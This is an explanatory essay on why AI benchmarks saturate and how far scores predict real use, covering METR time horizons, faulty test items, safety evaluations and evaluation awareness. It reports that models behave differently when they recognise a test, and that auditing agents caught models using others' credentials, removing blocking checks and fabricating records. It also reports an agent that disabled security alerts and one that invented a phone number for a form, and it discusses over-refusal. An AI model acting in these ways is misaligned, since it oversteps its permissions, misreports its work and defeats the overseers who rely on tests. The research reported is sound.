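A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, gives an approximate score of 6.25% for the leading model on the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. Most of the rise came in the last six months or so. In June Epoch AI issued a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the corrections may account for part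 of the rise.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's launch paper, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. That score puts this version of the test close to its most informative. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness but, because of saturation, only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the other.

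Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law, has stayed useful for longer. Understanding AI, which reports the two scores in the table, wrote in April that models might begin to saturate the exam in a year or two. The exam still separated models in September. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, Astra came last on the exam in the same OpenAI tables that showed near-perfect scores on other tests.

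Tests now often become outdated so quickly that developers keep changing the ones they report. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists five prominent benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-Bench, that had successors within two years. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its charts included tests such as Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The version number 0.1 suggests that the second test is very new.

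### How METR's suite ran out of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to avoid the limit of a 100% maximum score by measuring ability in hours. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

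METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), so if b were 1 (an invented value), it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the model runs, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

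The fit needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, h. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Results like these determine where the curve lies. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond most of the suite, and its position depends on a few long tasks.

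METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is about 4.2 times the estimate, while the estimate is about 2.7 times the lower limit. One would expect such a lopsided interval from a suite that is short of hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticises the suite for having only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, which means that one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

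On 20 November, METR published results from a renewed test suite, which includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a press report that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

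### How much headroom a test needs

If horizons double every four months, they double six times in two years, a factor of 64. To last two years, a suite introduced when the best models have a 16-hour horizon would need tasks of 1,024 hours (16 × 64), or about half a year of full-time work for one person.

This estimate is sensitive to both the doubling time and the starting task length. With the older doubling time of seven months, the suite would need tasks of about 170 hours, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, about 1,600 hours. If the best models can already complete 40-hour tasks and the doubling time is four months, a suite built now to last two years would need tasks of 2,560 hours, which is more than a year's work.

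Such tasks take a long time to calibrate as well as to write. Someone working 40 hours a week would need almost six months to complete a 1,024-hour task, and in that time the horizon of the best models would nearly triple. METR could instead estimate how long the task would take a person, but its measurements of models would then depend on a guess.

In a simple model, a new test arrives every B months and stays useful for L months. If L is less than B, no usable test exists for a fraction 1 − L/B of the time. With invented values of 12 months for B and 6 for L, that is half the time. This assumes tests arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, some overlap and leave longer gaps elsewhere, so the fraction rises to e^(−L/B), or 61% with the same values. In either case, funding a second team can reduce the time without a usable test, because two teams that release tests alternately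 would halve B.

In one real case, METR (2026) released the enlarged suite on 29 January, the notice about 16 hours followed 99 days later, and the next suite came 295 days after the January release. The best models were therefore beyond reliable measurement for 196 of the 295 days, or about two thirds of the cycle. This is only one cycle of one test. The January suite also still worked for weaker models, and it could show that a strong model's horizon was very probably long, but not how long.

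### Why tests wear out so fast

Esposito and Zhang's model of benchmark validity includes a formula for the discriminating power of a single item, which explains much of the problem:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is a function that peaks when θ equals c. The last term, z, is the item's exposure, which covers both contamination and how predictable the item has become to developers.

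Keeping θ near c requires people who can both write a problem that the best models fail and establish the right answer. Esposito and Zhang argue that platforms can recruit many people to write moderately difficult questions, but that hiring more of them does not produce hard ones. They add that leaks probably affect easy items first, since specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less widely. The remaining signal is therefore concentrated in the items that cost the most to replace.

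Long tasks are also expensive and slow to run. Kapoor and colleagues report that it cost about $20,000 for agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in an Anthropic experiment. Nobody is likely to repeat such an experiment hundreds of times to get a stable average. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks per model, even when the tasks already exist, because the software breaks and people have to review suspicious runs.

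Optimisation is the hardest cause to remove. Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, any task defined precisely enough for a benchmark can also be used for training, and some platforms that host evaluations also host training. Tests can lose their usefulness this way even when developers act in good faith. *How to game the METR plot* observes that many of the decisive tasks in METR's suite were security puzzles and machine-learning problems, and that OpenAI had openly aimed its coding models at those skills. The company had commercial reasons to do so, and as a side effect METR's test stopped being useful sooner.

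### Can combined scales rank the models anyway?

Progress may remain measurable even as individual tests stop being useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) fits the actual scores as closely as possible. A model that has saturated an easy benchmark can still get a higher C from a harder one. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, so the index separates models that many older tests cannot.

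This is a good answer to the claim that saturation has made progress unmeasurable, but the index's precision at the top depends on its hardest benchmarks. If a model scores near 100% on nine benchmarks out of ten, its position depends almost entirely on the tenth. Once it nears 100% on that one too, the index can do little more than put a lower limit on the model's ability. Epoch AI says that its analysis of recent acceleration was limited by the supply of benchmarks that span a wide enough range of models. Models can also tie on a combined index. Mowshowitz found the leading models tied at 62 in November on a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis, unless Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was run at its most expensive setting.

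A ranking is also not enough for some decisions. A company that has promised extra safeguards above a stated level of capability needs to know whether its model has crossed that level, and it can't learn that from a lead of 17 points on a scale with arbitrary units. A test for a dangerous skill gives the company grounds for ruling out the danger only while models do badly on it. Once they do well, the company loses those grounds, even if the test still ranks the models perfectly.

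### The charge of circularity

The more fundamental objection is the charge of circularity, that the argument relies on benchmarks to prove rapid growth and then calls them unreliable.

This is mostly a mistake when applied to saturation. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms can still show that someone went from 90 to 140, and it becomes useless only above 150. METR's suite worked best when models' time horizons were minutes or a few hours. The doubling rate comes largely from that range, while the May warning concerns longer horizons. The scores alone are enough to support the claim that tests quickly stop being useful. Even if models reach 98% by learning tricks specific to the test, the test can no longer separate them.

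The objection is stronger against the wider claim that capability in general is growing as fast as scores suggest. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a program can check, which are also the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most easily. Epoch AI acknowledges that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that the index behind this estimate also covers easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

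One way out of the circle is to study work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. Taken at face value, the length of task that agents could complete at a fixed, low success rate more than doubled in seven months, which fits rapid growth. However, the figures are OpenAI's own, and its researchers may have delegated different kinds of work in October.

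In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from company data. He finds that, at 80% success, the horizons projected from METR's chart and the Epoch index are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. This is a strong criticism of forecasts that treat a METR horizon as a length of ordinary office work, which METR itself warns against. But if real capability is growing slowly while scores rise quickly, test-makers still have to replace the tests just as often, and they learn less from each one.

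### Private, renewed and execution-based tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most familiar remedy. Secrecy holds down z, the exposure of the item, in the formula for discriminating power, but has no effect on c. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would have produced the opposite pattern. Within months Astra had solved almost the whole tier. Secrecy can make a rise in scores more believable, but it cannot keep a test hard for a model that has really improved.

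Replacing a test's items can restore its difficulty. In a recent example, Astra scored 100% on the security test ExploitBench. According to noze, its score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which makes the test informative again. Esposito and Zhang propose renewing tests continuously, with protected pools of live items, published procedures and public or quasi-public funding. The work this takes is easy to underestimate. For example, a hypothetical pool of 400 items that each stay useful for six months would need about 67 new items every month.

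Updating a test suite also makes its results harder to compare over time. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the shift to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. Keeping many old tasks in the new suite limits such jumps, and rerunning older models reveals them, but both use part of a limited budget.

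The UN panel recommends execution-based tests partly because they stay difficult for longer. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on this. METR's execution-based suite ran out of hard tasks within a few months of being enlarged. ARC-AGI-3 is also interactive, and its best Standard score rose from under 1% to over 60% in half a year. The format allows much longer tasks than a list of questions does, but it doesn't protect a test against optimisation if a program can check the result.

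Having AI models write the tests might be the cheapest way to speed up renewal, because the supply of hard items would grow along with capability. METR tried a version of this for its November suite by asking models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. For now the work still falls to scarce experts, though the result also shows that designing a good evaluation is itself a task on which models have plenty of room to improve.

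Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which experts study a few long, messy real tasks in detail. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. Evaluators can make such tasks as long as their budget allows, and a single success can alert them to an ability before it becomes common. But with one or two runs per model, chance can easily outweigh the difference between two agents, so Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the method as a way to rank them. The method also requires experts with time to read the agent's logs, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

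## Whether test scores predict performance in use

A test can clearly distinguish between the best models and still be a poor predictor of how well they will perform at work. If a coding model solves 80% of the problems on a benchmark, a company that buys it may expect it to fix about 80% of the bugs its customers report. That expectation is reasonable only if the model worked out its answers rather than recalling them, and if the benchmark scored those answers correctly. Fixing the company's bugs must also require the same skills as solving the benchmark's problems, in conditions no messier than the tester's, and the company's harness must work as well with the model as the tester's did.

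A buyer choosing between two models needs only a ranking, so a benchmark that overstates the performance of both by 20 points is still adequate. The same error could mislead a developer that needs to know whether its model has crossed a danger threshold.

### Remembered answers and faulty items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. The model edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the edit works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after programmers screened a larger benchmark for faulty problems. In *Why SWE-bench Verified No Longer Measures Frontier Coding Capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

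OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and concluded that at least 59.4% of the problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of these tests accept only one way of writing the fix. Others check for features that the problem description never mentions.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had struggled with, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, to be broken. As a share of the whole test, that is nearly double the original's 16.4%, although the headline figures of 59.4% and 30% make the successor look about half as faulty. The original may have more faults among the 362 problems outside the audit.

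OpenAI also found contamination. For some tasks, models from several developers could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not name. GPT-5.2 supplied the right name, and its chain of thought showed that it had memorized information from the release notes that announced it.

Contamination and faulty tests push a score in opposite directions. Let p be the share of problems that a model can really solve, e the share whose tests reject correct work, and k the share whose expected answers the model remembers. Its score is then roughly

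s = k + (1 − k)(1 − e)p

A model with p = 70% scores 59% on a test with e = 16% if it remembers none of the answers. If it remembers 27% of them, it scores 70%, which matches p. Two equally able models can therefore score 11 points apart, and a score may be accurate only because two errors cancel out.

Uncorrected faulty items matter most near the top of the scale, where many of a model's apparent failures may be errors in the test. This can happen even at an error rate far below the 42% that Epoch AI found in FrontierMath. If 5% of a test's items reject correct answers, those rejections account for about 5% of the apparent failures of a model that can solve half the problems, but about 71% for a model that can solve 98%.

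### Scores for the wrong ability

A test with no leaks or errors may still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. In a medical example from Kapoor and colleagues, a model that always guesses when it is unsure gains marks on a multiple-choice exam, but the same habit is harmful in a model that advises doctors.

The AI Index reports that 5% of clinical AI studies used real clinical data, which suggests that researchers rarely check for a mismatch between test scores and performance in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI agents, of which 83% measured technical performance and 30% evaluated the system from the users' point of view. Only 15% did both, and researchers need both to learn whether a higher score makes a system more useful.

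Safety tests have a similar problem. Many of them count refusals, which Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) criticises. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail a person in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that 79% of the benchmarks it covers reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, which ignores severity. A model that is occasionally rude could therefore get the same score as one that occasionally explains how to poison someone.

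Anthropic also warns against tests that consist of a single prompt. In its example, reported by Business Standard, a user disguises a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative, and asks for help one step at a time. Each question looks harmless, and the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and failing the tested model if any reply is inappropriate. This advice comes from the company's own experience, not from an experiment on how far single-prompt tests mislead.

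Anthropic's grading rule also changes what the score means. A model with a 99% chance of giving a safe reply at every point in a conversation will fail about 18% of 20-reply conversations. It would score much worse on the new test than on a single-prompt test, even though its replies don't become less safe as the conversation goes on.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) avoids this confusion by measuring the rate of safe replies at each turn, including turns after the first unsafe reply. The rate declined as conversations went on. The study measured the pressure from the adversary separately, and the results suggest that stronger prompts did not cause the decline. This is better evidence that single-prompt tests overstate safety for users who are trying to get harmful answers, though ordinary users may not see the same decline.

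### Tidy conditions and helpful harnesses

Benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work, such as vague instructions and colleagues who change their minds, so scores tend to overstate a model's ability. But test environments can also add artificial obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent able to do a task may fail because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs), a limit on the number of requests, or a badly made button.

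In a study that Caban describes, Seshadri and colleagues compared customers simulated by AI models with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so an average score across the two groups would have been too high for the first and too low for the second.

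Some tests reward an agent for doing nothing. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In the same study, agents that took no action passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged. An airline would be wrong to read a 38% score as evidence of modest skill.

Testing models under more realistic conditions can be dangerous. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access after incidents of its own. This was a sensible precaution, but models that will have internet access in use now face fewer tests with it.

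The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features. That difference is larger than the 33 points between Astra's Standard score and Claude Opus 5's. ARC Prize rightly treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between models, but the higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features, provided the customer's tasks resemble the benchmark's games. A customer who builds a harness from scratch can't rely on either score.

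### How small errors compound

An agent that carries out a long task has many chances to go wrong. If it completes each step correctly with probability r, and a single error ruins the task, it completes an n-step task with probability rⁿ. An agent with r = 99% completes 90% of ten-step tasks, while an agent with r = 99.9% completes 99%. On a 500-step task, the first agent succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second 61%. Two agents that score nine points apart on a short test can therefore differ much more in how useful they are for long tasks.

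The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their mistakes. If the weaker agent corrected half its errors, its success rate on the 500-step task would rise from 0.7% to about 8%. Short tests give little information about this ability because agents hardly have time to make a mistake, notice it and recover.

Caban describes another kind of compounding, which affects the evaluation instead of the agent. An agent test has three stages: someone generates the tasks, a simulation supplies the users or the surroundings, and a judge scores the result. Caban assigns each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

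V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

In Caban's example, task generation loses 30% of the valid signal, simulation 20% and judging 25%. The evaluation then retains at most 42% of the signal (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

Caban rightly calls this a heuristic bound, not a theorem. The multiplication assumes that the losses are independent. If validity means the share of tasks that a stage leaves sound, and the same tasks go wrong at every stage, 70% survive. If different tasks go wrong at each stage, only 25% do. Caban also could not quantify the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined, so the 42% is an illustration. Good judging cannot make up for a bad task. Even if several judges agree perfectly about an agent's conversation with an unrealistic customer, their agreement doesn't show how the agent would treat a real one.

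### Novices in a laboratory

Biology offers the clearest test of whether scores overstate a danger. Someone who knows the steps of a laboratory procedure can still contaminate the sample. In a review of biological risk tests, Epoch AI wrote that the tests arguably fail to measure important physical bottlenecks and that studies of people doing laboratory work are probably necessary.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with help from AI models or with only the internet. The tasks together modelled how researchers construct a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference on this main endpoint was not statistically significant.

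Models of that period did well on written biology tests, so the result is evidence that those scores overstated how much the models would help a beginner. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Because so few people finished the sequence, the rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on completion is wide. It runs from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of six, which would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

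The trial also doesn't show that companies were wrong to add safeguards in 2025. Epoch AI judged that the existing tests made the risk plausible but weren't strong evidence for it, and that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. The finding applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and later models or users with some training might produce a different result.

### What open-world evaluations can find

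Kapoor and colleagues look to open-world evaluations for evidence that tests understate ability. They classify evaluations by five features. At the open-world end, the agent works with live services, each task would take a person days or weeks, and there are only one or a few tasks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading its logs. An evaluation can count as open-world without having all five features.

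The agent in the iPhone app trial ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, on a virtual Mac with its own email and developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model costs. Two dry runs exposed faults in the setup. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

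People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or a crash in the harness caused four of these interventions. The other was avoidable. The agent had lost track of where its login credentials were, and it recovered after asking for help. An automated benchmark that allowed no help would have recorded a failure, understating the ability of an agent that could do nearly all the work. The trial cannot show how often benchmarks understate ability in this way, because it did not compare the result with any benchmark score.

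The logs also recorded flaws in the agent's work. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that counted Apple's approval as full success would have correctly shown that the agent could get an app published, but it would have overstated the quality of the work.

Cost is one limit of the method. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went to building and submitting the app, and the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked, so the price of a second run would be hard to predict. The evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to the difficulty of the task. Expert reviewers' time is an additional cost.

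Open-world evaluations are also hard to repeat. Apple may change its forms, and next year's agent may find a published account of this year's run, which would then partly explain a higher success rate. One success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. A government worried about spam in app stores should care about that first success, because spammers can also try 50 times, while a business that needs one working app should care about the 5% rate.

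Comparisons between agents are less reliable for the same reason, and vague claims make them worse. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state in advance which ability a success would demonstrate. Anthropic's C compiler impressed people who compared it with what earlier agents could do and disappointed those who compared it with what a good engineer would have written. The two groups were judging different abilities, and Anthropic had not made clear which one it was measuring.

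Open-world tests can also show less ability than expected. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Coding benchmarks would have measured the engineering but not the judgement that the research required. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the papers' authors had already settled on their own answers, which may have made them hard to please.

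### Comparing scores with behaviour in use

The most direct way to learn whether test scores predict performance in use is to measure the same models in both settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models respond to warnings in a test and in real use. Models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use. But the test understated how well some models behaved. These models often reasoned about what they were expected to do in the test, and they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

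That result fits the distinction between a buyer who needs a ranking and a developer who needs a level. Naam's comparison of projected time horizons with those in companies' own work also concerned the level, and found an error of more than thirtyfold. Both comparisons depend on the developers, who own the data on real use. OpenAI's post gives no correlation, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the test predicted behaviour.

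Anthropic has made a similar comparison in reverse. After its models were involved in real cybersecurity incidents, it tested them for the behaviours it had seen, such as recklessness and a willingness to probe boundaries. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, stood out for its poor results. The tests evidently detected something real, but Anthropic would have had to choose them before the incident for the result to count as a prediction. It already knew which behaviours to look for, and a developer with hundreds of tests can nearly always find one that a troublesome model failed.

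### Field trials and validity reports

Field trials measure performance in use directly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on *harmful capability uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a frontier model beyond what conventional tools allow. The comparison with conventional tools matters because a model that recites dangerous instructions adds little if a search engine finds the same ones. Hong and colleagues' trial made this comparison.

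Precise trials need many people. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Trials are also slow, and by the time theirs appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. It might be better to run trials occasionally, check which cheap tests correlate with their results, and rely on those tests in between. This would take several trials with different models, because a single trial cannot establish a correlation.

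Validity reporting takes fewer resources, since testers publish their reasons for believing that a score means what they claim. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as experiments and asks, as scientific journal clubs do, what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Anthropic has more specific criteria for tests of how models affect users' wellbeing, asking that the scenarios resemble real use and that testers access the model in the same way and in the same environment as the users at risk. Parents, for example, may learn little about the app their children use from a test run through a programming interface.

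Reports should also show how far judges agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers are safe. If two judges each labelled 95% of answers safe at random, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the two random judges, it is about 0. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer may release a model. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to illustrate known faults, so the proportion may be lower across the field.

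Evaluators usually check AI judges against human judgement. An AI judge can mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful instructions. A validity report does not change the test, so it helps only if readers act on it, and a developer with a flattering score has little incentive to publish reasons to doubt that score.

### Testing after release

Monitoring real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an internal agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took the instruction to cover security alerts as well as chat, so it disabled the alerts.

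Monitoring also covers far more cases than testing. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts. A developer must observe about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 600,000 if its monitor catches only half the failures. A popular service can reach these numbers, but by then its users may have suffered several failures. Releasing a model to a small group first limits the harm, but the evidence then takes longer to collect.

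OpenAI acknowledges other limits. Users and tasks change over time, so failures may rise because people have begun asking for harder things. Safeguards that block a harmful action also prevent the developer from seeing what the model would have done next. Findings from OpenAI's own researchers may not apply to other workplaces.

To compare models on equal terms, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model imitates the responses of the software tools, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. This method keeps the variety of real tasks, but the imitated responses can contain inconsistencies that reveal them as artificial, so OpenAI has to keep checking the results against live use. The conversations also come from people who were using an earlier model, and may not include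 the more ambitious requests that a better one would attract.

Some failures are too harmful to leave for users to discover. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large computing budget to alter a model's tasks and surroundings until the model misbehaves. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Developers can use these audits to decide which safeguards to strengthen before release, but not to estimate how often users will encounter the same failures, because the agents search for the conditions that produce them.

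## Models that recognise or exploit a test

Testers usually assume that a model treats a test item as it would treat the same task from a customer. This assumption fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test, or if it exploits the scoring rule. A learner driver who knows that her passenger is an examiner may still drive as usual. If she slows down because of the examiner, the test shows that she can drive safely but not that she will do so when driving without one. If she has obtained the marking sheet and does only what earns marks, a pass doesn't even show that she can drive.

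A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Recognition alone only removes one reason to trust that the model will behave the same way in use. A change in behaviour is worse, because the misconduct rate in the test then overstates or understates the rate in use. A model that exploits the scoring rule raises its score without doing the work, so the score is not an accurate measure even of its performance on the test.

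A simple bound shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a test finds misconduct in a share T of runs, and the model recognises the test in a share a of them. In the remaining runs, its misconduct rate is at most

T/(1 − a)

If T is 1%, that rate could be as high as 5% when a is 80%, and 50% when a is 98%. These are worst cases, in which the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test. If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises the test, the rate is 1%.

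### How researchers measure recognition

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Joe Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement, in 2025, of how well models recognise tests. Needham's group collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models to tell them apart. The group reported the results as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

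Li and colleagues tried twelve models, most of them newer, on 746 transcripts. They asked the model up to five either-or questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real need or an assessment, and used the share of "test" answers as the transcript's score. The AUROC for these scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families.

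Seemingly harmless design choices affect these figures. Needham's group picked questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model, which can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Every model also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The best and worst models differ by only 0.13, so these biases can change the ranking.

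A model can give opposite answers about the same transcript, depending on the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the origin of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, it nearly always answered that they came from a test. When they asked about the motivation behind the tasks, it almost never gave that answer. There may be no single answer to whether a model "knows" it is being tested.

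A model that can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked may never consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. Counting how often a model mentions testing in its written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

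In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of where these remarks came from. The frequency of the remarks in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of o3's capability training. This training came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. The remarks never appeared in capability tests, so o3 was not calling every test an alignment test.

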